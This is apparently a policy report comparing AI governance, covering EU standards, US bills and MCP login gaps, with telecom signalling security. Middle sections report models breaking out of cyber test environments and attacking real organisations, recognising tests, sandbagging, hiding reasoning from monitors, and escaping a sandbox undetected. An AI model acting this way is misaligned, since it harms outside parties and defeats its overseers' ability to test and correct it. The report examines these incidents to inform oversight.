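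In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up standards development. If a draft did well in the public consultation, they could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but critics' objections, even sound ones, cannot change the version that companies use first.

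The first standard, EN 18286, describes the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI need. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. By then the EU had postponed the rules the standard supports. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

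The late standards were one reason for the postponement, and companies gained time because a committee they took part in was slow. Smith's explanations can account for the delay without anyone having deliberately caused it, but when lawmakers make a duty depend on an unfinished standard, they give the people writing it influence over when the duty begins.

Participation has been another concern. The European Ombudsman investigated the process and questioned the Commission about its transparency and inclusiveness. JTC 21 had set up a group to bring in more kinds of participant, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) told its members that anyone from a participating country could comment on a draft, even without belonging to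 a standards body. But commenting gives less influence than attending meetings for years, which large companies can more easily afford. The EU has tried to narrow the gap by providing more than €7 million to support over 900 European standards experts.

### Europe's code for general-purpose models

The EU relies on a separate code of practice for frontier models because no harmonised standard covers them yet. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including AI developers, academics and civil society groups, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" in a statement urging companies to sign, which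 was quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. AI companies could argue over the drafts, but unlike the companies that write 3GPP's specifications, they did not have the final say.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies whose models could pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. Each of these companies writes its own framework, but the code prescribes much of its content. For example, a company must say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors how it is managed, and who provides independent assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how to interpret that requirement, and it came out more than a year after companies began signing.

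In December 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list. This is a much better result than the GSMA had with its leasing code, most likely because the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the code explains that companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. Signing is also meant to reduce paperwork. The code does not create a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office can question a signatory without having to rebut one.

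The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order changes and withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company. For models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) put the new enforcement team at 38 people. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, thought the requests marked the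 end of a very cooperative period (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An official had told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about a recent break-in by an autonomous AI system.

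*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its practices matched the code. This is OpenAI's own account, but the AI Office can test it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced broader but weaker promises. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and keep the ability to shut down models under their control.

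Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already restricts outside testers could argue that it complies. The signatories also promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in countries whose authorities have done neither.

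The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories and was open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, now including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism seems fair, because the text sets no shared limits on risk and gives no one the job of checking.

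### The bills before Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53 or the EU code. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to Obernolte's office. The bill grew out of their much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws.

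The July bill was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported it, said the bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill would also take precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. Trahan has since revised it.

By 4 December there were three major proposals, and Congress had passed none of them. The newsletter Transformer compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

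- **The revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

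### The draft law that Anthropic wrote

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

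Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Officials would have to prove the danger to a court, and the bill would override some state laws, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

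Anthropic's leaked AI bill left some safety advocates "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Hashim also feared that passing it would forestall stronger laws. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) noted that it was unusual for a company with a reputation for promoting safety to be on the defensive.

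Anthropic replied that the bill put into legal language proposals it had promoted publicly since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said congressional offices had wanted to see what the ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. Some of its newer ideas, such as pacing the development of frontier models, were not yet ready. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepted that a company need not circulate its ideal bill, but called offering this one as a starting point a bad sign.

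Cimino's explanation is reasonable as far as it goes, and a bill that required evaluators to report would bind Anthropic more than current federal law does. The critics' best point is about the word "imminent", because a model can be dangerous long before anyone can show that a disaster is close, and the developer would often hold the evidence.

### The arguments over who should write the rules

The main argument for letting industry write the standards is that developers know more about their models. They see new abilities and failures first, and they can test a model months before release. Without their help, an official might require a test that every model passes, or one that the next generation of models makes useless. Companies are also more likely to follow rules that their own engineers consider workable.

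Supporters add that legislation is too slow. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work for AI. But he wanted independent verifiers the government could count on, so his argument favours flexible rules, which companies need not write.

In Europe, 13 appointed experts consulted the industry and finished the code for general-purpose models in less than a year. JTC 21, a large committee that had to reach agreement, adopted its first standard more than three years after the first request. The tasks differed, however, and JTC 21 is not a purely industrial body.

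The case against industry-written standards starts with the companies' interests. A developer that sets its own threshold has a reason to put it where its next model will pass, especially if a competitor is about to release something. Large companies may also prefer rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. People who would suffer from an accident have little say, and officials who lack expertise may accept the industry's text because they cannot write a better one. Even a company with good intentions may write a standard that misses weaknesses researchers have already found.

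The industry's strongest argument for writing the standards is that outsiders cannot test unreleased models without access to them. That justifies a role for developers in running or hosting the tests, but it does not show that they should also decide what counts as a pass. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, commented on a blueprint for federal rules that assumed a new market of private assessors. The institute thought that, with only about five frontier developers, testing by the government could be faster and more independent. That would depend on whether CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

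The institute also thought the other duties would have little effect without liability for severe harm, and that the blueprint had not yet turned that principle into a workable rule. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the same gap, since only the state can sue a developer for breaking its own framework.

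## Known weaknesses in AI agent protocols and safety tests

The AI laws and codes now in force rely heavily on tests that developers run or commission. Researchers know several ways those tests can mislead, and they know that many connections between AI systems and other software require no login. A standard helps with a known weakness only if it includes a remedy in good time, it requires companies to act, and someone checks whether they have.

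### A protocol without a compulsory login

A language model on its own can only produce text. To book a meeting or update a database, it has to work as an agent, using other programs on someone's behalf, and each program needs a connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, standardises these connections. Whoever offers a tool runs a program called a server, and an AI application connects to it, gets a list of the available tools, and lets the model use them. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed equipment, lists file access, database queries and running commands among the things a server can offer.

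Censys explains that MCP servers generally run on the user's own computer or inside a trusted network, and that the specification does not require clients to prove who they are. That is reasonable for a server on the same laptop as the AI application, but not for one on the public internet, where any stranger who finds it can see what it offers and perhaps use it.

MCP's developers began writing rules for logins in 2025 and overhauled them that June. The rules are based on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, which gives an application a limited pass, called a token, instead of the user's password. Since June 2025 an application using OAuth has had to name the server it wants a token for, according to WorkOS (2026), and the server has had to check that the token is meant for it. A token for one service should therefore not work at another. In November the developers also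 let applications ask for further permissions as needed, rather than all at once, according to the protocol's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The largest revision since MCP's launch followed on 28 July 2026. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, on the foundation's site, Jaiswal (2026) told developers to expect changes to how applications and servers communicate, including authorization. Applications should now identify themselves with every request, according to the change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). However, the application supplies this name itself, so the name does not prove who sent the request.

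In technical standards, "must" is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and "optional" leaves the choice to the developer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (November 2025) makes authorization optional. Under that text, servers reached over the web should have it, and those that run locally should not, because they can take their credentials from the computer they run on. WorkOS reports that authorization was still optional in July 2026.

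The binding requirements apply only if a developer chooses to use authorization. A public server with no login can therefore comply with the standard, while one whose login skips the token check does not. Even Diameter was stricter, because every implementation had to support encryption, although operators could leave it off. WorkOS, which sells login software, says that many developers still omit the token requirements. Descope (2025), another supplier, notes that the MCP standard has since made some of its earlier recommendations compulsory for developers who use authorization.

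### How many servers are open

Outsiders can find MCP servers by scanning the internet, and several have counted those that don't require a login. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* described a search by the security company Knostic, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported another by Bitsight, which sells cyber risk ratings. Bloomberry studied companies that run MCP servers, and TheVibeish's *518 MCP Servers Scanned* looked at a smaller set. Censys made the largest count, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026).

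| Source | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 1,862 exposed servers; all 119 that staff checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
| SiliconANGLE, on Bitsight | December 2025 | Roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization |
| TheVibeish | December 2025 to February 2026 | 41% of 518 servers had no authentication |
| Bloomberry | Updated March 2026 | 38.7% of the servers whose method it could determine had no authentication |
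| Backlist, on Censys | May 2026 | 12,520 exposed servers at 8,758 internet addresses |

The totals do not show a trend, because each team searched differently. The two percentages are more useful. They come from different, non-random samples, but they suggest that about four in ten of the servers researchers could reach had no login in early 2026. Some of those may be harmless, since a server that searches public documents hardly needs a login. Being able to list a server's tools also does not mean being able to use them, and none of the counts measured how many open servers gave access to anything sensitive. Several of the companies that did the counting also sell security products.

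Bloomberry found that 81% of the companies running MCP servers had fewer than 200 employees, and such companies seldom have many security staff. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined two weeks of logs from one small, ordinary web host and found strangers probing it for both.

### Where the likeness to SS7 ends

Both protocols started in trusted settings, SS7 among a small group of telephone companies and MCP on the user's own machine. Both then spread to more participants without making newcomers prove who they were. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that an MCP connection can also involve several organisations, with a user, an AI application and a number of servers that each depend on the others' checks. The French traveller's messages similarly pass through carriers that her operator doesn't control.

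But an MCP server's owner can fix the problem alone by requiring a login, whereas the French operator cannot refuse unknown queries without cutting off its customers abroad. Much of the harm from an open server also falls on its owner, who therefore has more reason to act than an operator has to protect another network's customers. MCP is also young enough to change. Its maintainers have revised it repeatedly and were willing in July 2026 to break compatibility with older software, which nobody could do to SS7 once hundreds of networks relied on it.

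Leaving the servers open is therefore harder to excuse than leaving SS7 links unencrypted. It is more like the case of the European operators that had no signalling filter in 2017, although they could have installed one without waiting for anyone else. The most likely explanations are cost, inattention and a standard that allows the omission.

One limit does carry over from telecom signalling to AI agents. A token shows that a user has given an agent permission, but not whether a particular request is a good idea. An agent with valid credentials can make a harmful request because its user wants it to, or because it has misunderstood its task or something it has read. A 5G gateway has the same problem when a genuine operator sells access to a surveillance company.

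### Test environments with a way out

To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, developers give it a simulated network and ask it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. They switch off the model's usual safeguards to see everything it can do, so isolating the test environment matters a great deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of such an environment. Nine days later Anthropic reported three cases of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to search their records.

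By September the total was four. In Anthropic's fuller account, the same outside partner had built all the tests and had left them connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, and did not say which systems they were allowed to attack. The results differed in each case:

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
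- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.
- **An internal research model** broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task.

The last of these happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It notified the affected organisations and signed an agreement giving METR access to its staff and records for an investigation.

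In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After rerunning parts of the transcripts, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to the campaigner Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company later backed away from that wording, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

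Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It also acknowledged that it had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one.

A separate case showed that incorrect wiring was only part of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their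 design, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Keeping dangerous tests off the internet is an old precaution, but neither a skilled government tester nor a leading developer had applied it reliably. So far, each organisation has set its own remedies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company was making after the incidents, and Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. No other organisation has to adopt these measures. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so that part of the law would probably not have applied. The public learned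 of these incidents mainly because the companies and the institute chose to publish them.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

In at least two of the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the model treated the real internet as a simulation. Evaluators also worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. If it does, the test result is weak evidence of what the model will do after release.

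The possibility that models can tell when they are being tested has been public since at least March 2024, when Anthropic staff reported that Claude 3 Opus had remarked during a test that someone might be testing it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covered a related danger, "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, but only as a subject for research, without the thresholds and safeguards attached to the main risks. The EU's code for general-purpose models, finished that July, goes further by asking signatories to use testing methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. But it can only ask for the best methods available, and nobody yet has one that rules out such deception.

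Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a replication of the original scenario, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether they would have held back on the real internet or convinced themselves that it was also a simulation, as Mythos 5 had.

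METR, an outside reviewer, told Anthropic it was concerned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might weaken the company's evidence about the model, according to a summary on PulseAugur. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness might be more common than the company believed. The admission is useful, but readers cannot tell from it how much to discount the test results, and no standard requires developers to measure the effect in the same way or publish what they find.

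### Reasoning that does not appear in the text

In July Anthropic made claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models wrote about their situation, and in September it conceded that those claims were too strong for that evidence. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Developers commonly have a second AI system read those steps, along with the agent's actions, and flag anything that looks wrong. This works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text.

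In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind made automatic monitoring of written reasoning the first safeguard for models that might come to undermine human control. The company recognised that this might stop being enough once models could reason in ways the monitor could not follow, but left the next safeguard to further research. The EU code mentions transparency into written reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard that companies might choose. The Frontier Model Forum can advise its members on the subject but cannot make them keep their models' reasoning readable.

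In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), UK AISI warned that developers might lose this means of oversight. The report drew on 25 interviews with experts and covered developers' checks before release, the monitoring of models in use and the investigation of incidents. On 2 December the institute published measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

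One experiment had models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student six minutes or less, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this without being told.

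Another experiment told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the institute tested an unreleased version with its safeguards off. The newest model it tested, whose developer it did not name, reached 32%. The results show that a monitor that performed acceptably on last year's models cannot be assumed to work on this year's, but not that models could escape a well-built sandbox, since this one was deliberately weak.

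UK AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as more important because nobody can yet guarantee that these systems will behave as intended. A public body has thus published both a warning and measurements of this weakness within seven months, which telecoms regulators never managed for signalling. However, no rule sets a level of readability below which a developer has to stop or add other safeguards.

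### What outside reviewers saw, and what they could publish

METR has done the most to check developers' claims from outside. For its 2026 reviews, it read versions of Anthropic's risk reports that were not public. In March, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In May, METR (2026) judged that a February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

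Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR reviewed the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

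The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and METR says the company prompted only minor changes. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, outsiders might never have learned that it existed.

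Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms for later work. A METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its assessments. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no shares in the company. It also said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The phone industry kept its filtering guidelines private on the grounds that publishing them would help malicious actors.

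The first large assessment with wider access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and had won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a real safety concern if faster progress is itself dangerous, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, so an outsider cannot tell from the stated reason which motive mattered more.

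METR's accompanying table of what it could and could not discuss at least lets readers see where the gaps are. METR also did not tone down its conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

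Such checks still depend on the company's invitation. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed in the August report a lapse that outsiders could hardly have detected. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

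The company can also change the promises a reviewer would judge it by. Calvin complained that the third version of its safety framework dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that its separate legal compliance framework contained nothing binding on the models it uses internally. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility, which has some value when tests go out of date within months. But in its August report, Anthropic treats internal use as a more likely source of catastrophic harm from misaligned models than use by customers, so the compliance framework is less demanding where the company itself considers the danger greater.

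## Which lessons from the phone networks apply to AI

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) makes the nearest published comparison, between the protocols for AI agents and those of the internet. Like the designers of the phone networks, the internet's designers began with a small community whose members trusted one another, and they left out any check on who had sent a message. Security came later and spread slowly. Engineers had standardised HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. DNSSEC, which authenticates the internet's directory of names, dates from 2005 and still has single-digit adoption. Bucknall and colleagues blame upfront costs, poor coordination and competition from insecure versions that people already used. All three also held back the fixes for SS7.

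Other authors have compared AI with nuclear power, aviation and medicine, but the parallels with phone signalling appear to have no published source. Those parallels are inferences, as are this table's ratings of AI on the five conditions that seemed to matter in other industries.

| Condition | Phone signalling | Frontier models | Agents' connections to tools (MCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper can exclude those who do not comply | Rarely | In the EU, on paper; elsewhere rarely | Possibly |
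| Those who must pay for the fix suffer from the flaw and do not profit from it | Mostly no | For everyday failures, not disasters | Mostly yes |
| Outsiders can see who complies | No | Partly | Partly |
| The fix helps its first adopter | Filters yes, encryption no | Yes, but it may cost ground to rivals | Yes |
| Others refuse the insecure version after a set date | No | Rarely | No |

### Who could shut out a careless developer

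A phone operator that blocks a foreign network cuts off customers who travel there. AI developers do not depend on one another in this way, so excluding one would be more like Google's decision to stop trusting Entrust's certificates. But there are only about five frontier developers, far fewer than there are certificate issuers. A government or bank that had built its work around one company's models would hesitate to give them up.

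Cloud companies are one candidate for the job, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and many developers rent it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that they act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. They could reach even the models that a developer keeps for its own use. However, some developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with one provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the largest providers, also develop models, so they would be policing their competitors or their own staff. A provider also earns a lot from a big developer, which would give it a reason to be lenient, as a card company has with a busy shop.

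Large customers have some power too. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), developers can hardly sell to big companies without general liability and cyber insurance, so customers already set conditions. They could add safety terms, much as the card companies bind shops through the shops' banks. Similarly, HTTPS became common partly because the US government required it on all federal websites by the end of 2016. But customers will mostly ask about errors and leaked data, which affect their own business, and they have less reason to ask whether a model might help a stranger make a weapon.

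Insurers could in principle refuse to cover a careless developer, but they are withdrawing from AI coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered them clauses excluding generative AI from January 2026, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. By July, insurers were "moving very quickly" to limit their exposure, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Trout adds that ordinary policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

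Trout wants the law to require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. Such an insurer could demand the same safeguards from all of them and would not have to lower its standards to win business. There is good reason to doubt the plan, because insured companies may take less care and there is no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base prices. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not fund the research. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants government help to build an AI insurance market, but mainly so that more businesses will use AI.

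The remaining possible gatekeepers are regulators, and the strongest of these so far is the EU's AI Office, which can order a model off the European market. Ofcom had similar leverage over Global Title leasing because it controlled British numbers, but its power stopped at the border. The AI Office's power has the same limit, since a developer that lost access to Europe could go on training the model and using it at home.

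### Who is harmed, and who pays

When a phone network gives a tracking company access, the victims are usually other operators' customers. Trout argues that competition pushes AI developers to fix frequent failures, such as invented answers, because customers notice them and go elsewhere. A company that prevents a rare disaster gains no comparable advantage. This fits the record of Responsible Care, which reduced accidents but did not speed up cuts in pollution.

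As evidence that developers neglect the rare disasters, Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey records opinions, and people in most fields would probably like more money for safety. A better argument is that rivals can copy much of what a company learns about safety, so each company has reason to spend less on it than would be best for all of them.

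Phone operators could profit from the flaw itself, because tracking companies paid them to rent addresses on their networks. AI developers make money by releasing models quickly, which leaves less time for checks, but they earn nothing when a model breaks out of a test, so they have no such income to defend. A major AI disaster would also be hard to hide, whereas an operator may never learn that someone used its address for tracking.

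Trout thinks that developers would plausibly be liable for much of the damage from a catastrophe. In 2025 Trout examined whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest technology companies could, but several start-ups would probably go bankrupt, though Anthropic might survive by raising more money. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion on the stock market, so that part of the analysis is out of date, but a larger bill could still be more than developers can pay. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of insurers. Its insurance had also not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

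Several authors look to nuclear power for a solution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to make the plant's operator liable, limit the amount, and require insurance or a government guarantee. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the most insurance the nuclear industry can obtain. A cap makes the risk insurable, but the public bears any losses above it, and the operator has less reason to prevent the worst accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear one.

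Liability would be more effective for AI than for signalling, because a victim of phone tracking rarely learns who sent the query or through which network. The victim of a break-in by an AI system can often find out whose model it was. The companies that Claude models attacked did, although they learned it from Anthropic.

### What outsiders can see

Testing SS7 required a connection to a private network, but anyone can open an account and test a released AI model, or scan the internet for MCP servers that have no login. This easier access is an advantage, and partly explains why researchers have described AI's weaknesses much faster than signalling's.

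But customers cannot see the most important safeguards. No outsider could have seen that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on its contractors' platforms for nearly a year. The public knows roughly as much about these safeguards as the FCC knew about firewalls when American carriers assured it that theirs worked.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while people are using them, finds that a company's statements about its own compliance mean little without a trusted outside verifier. Pure self-regulation provides no such verifier, though industry bodies could improve on this by setting up accredited laboratories or independent auditors. According to the paper, self-regulation does have an advantage in monitoring models' written reasoning. That is plausible, since developers decide how they train their models and can read everything the models write. However,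 developers have not agreed on a minimum level of readability for that reasoning.

Listing on the stock market may lead AI companies to disclose a little more. The public learned of the gaps in Anthropic's insurance from the prospectus the company had to file before selling shares. But Verizon and AT&T have been listed for decades, and their investors never learned much about how the two companies defended SS7.

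### The price of going first

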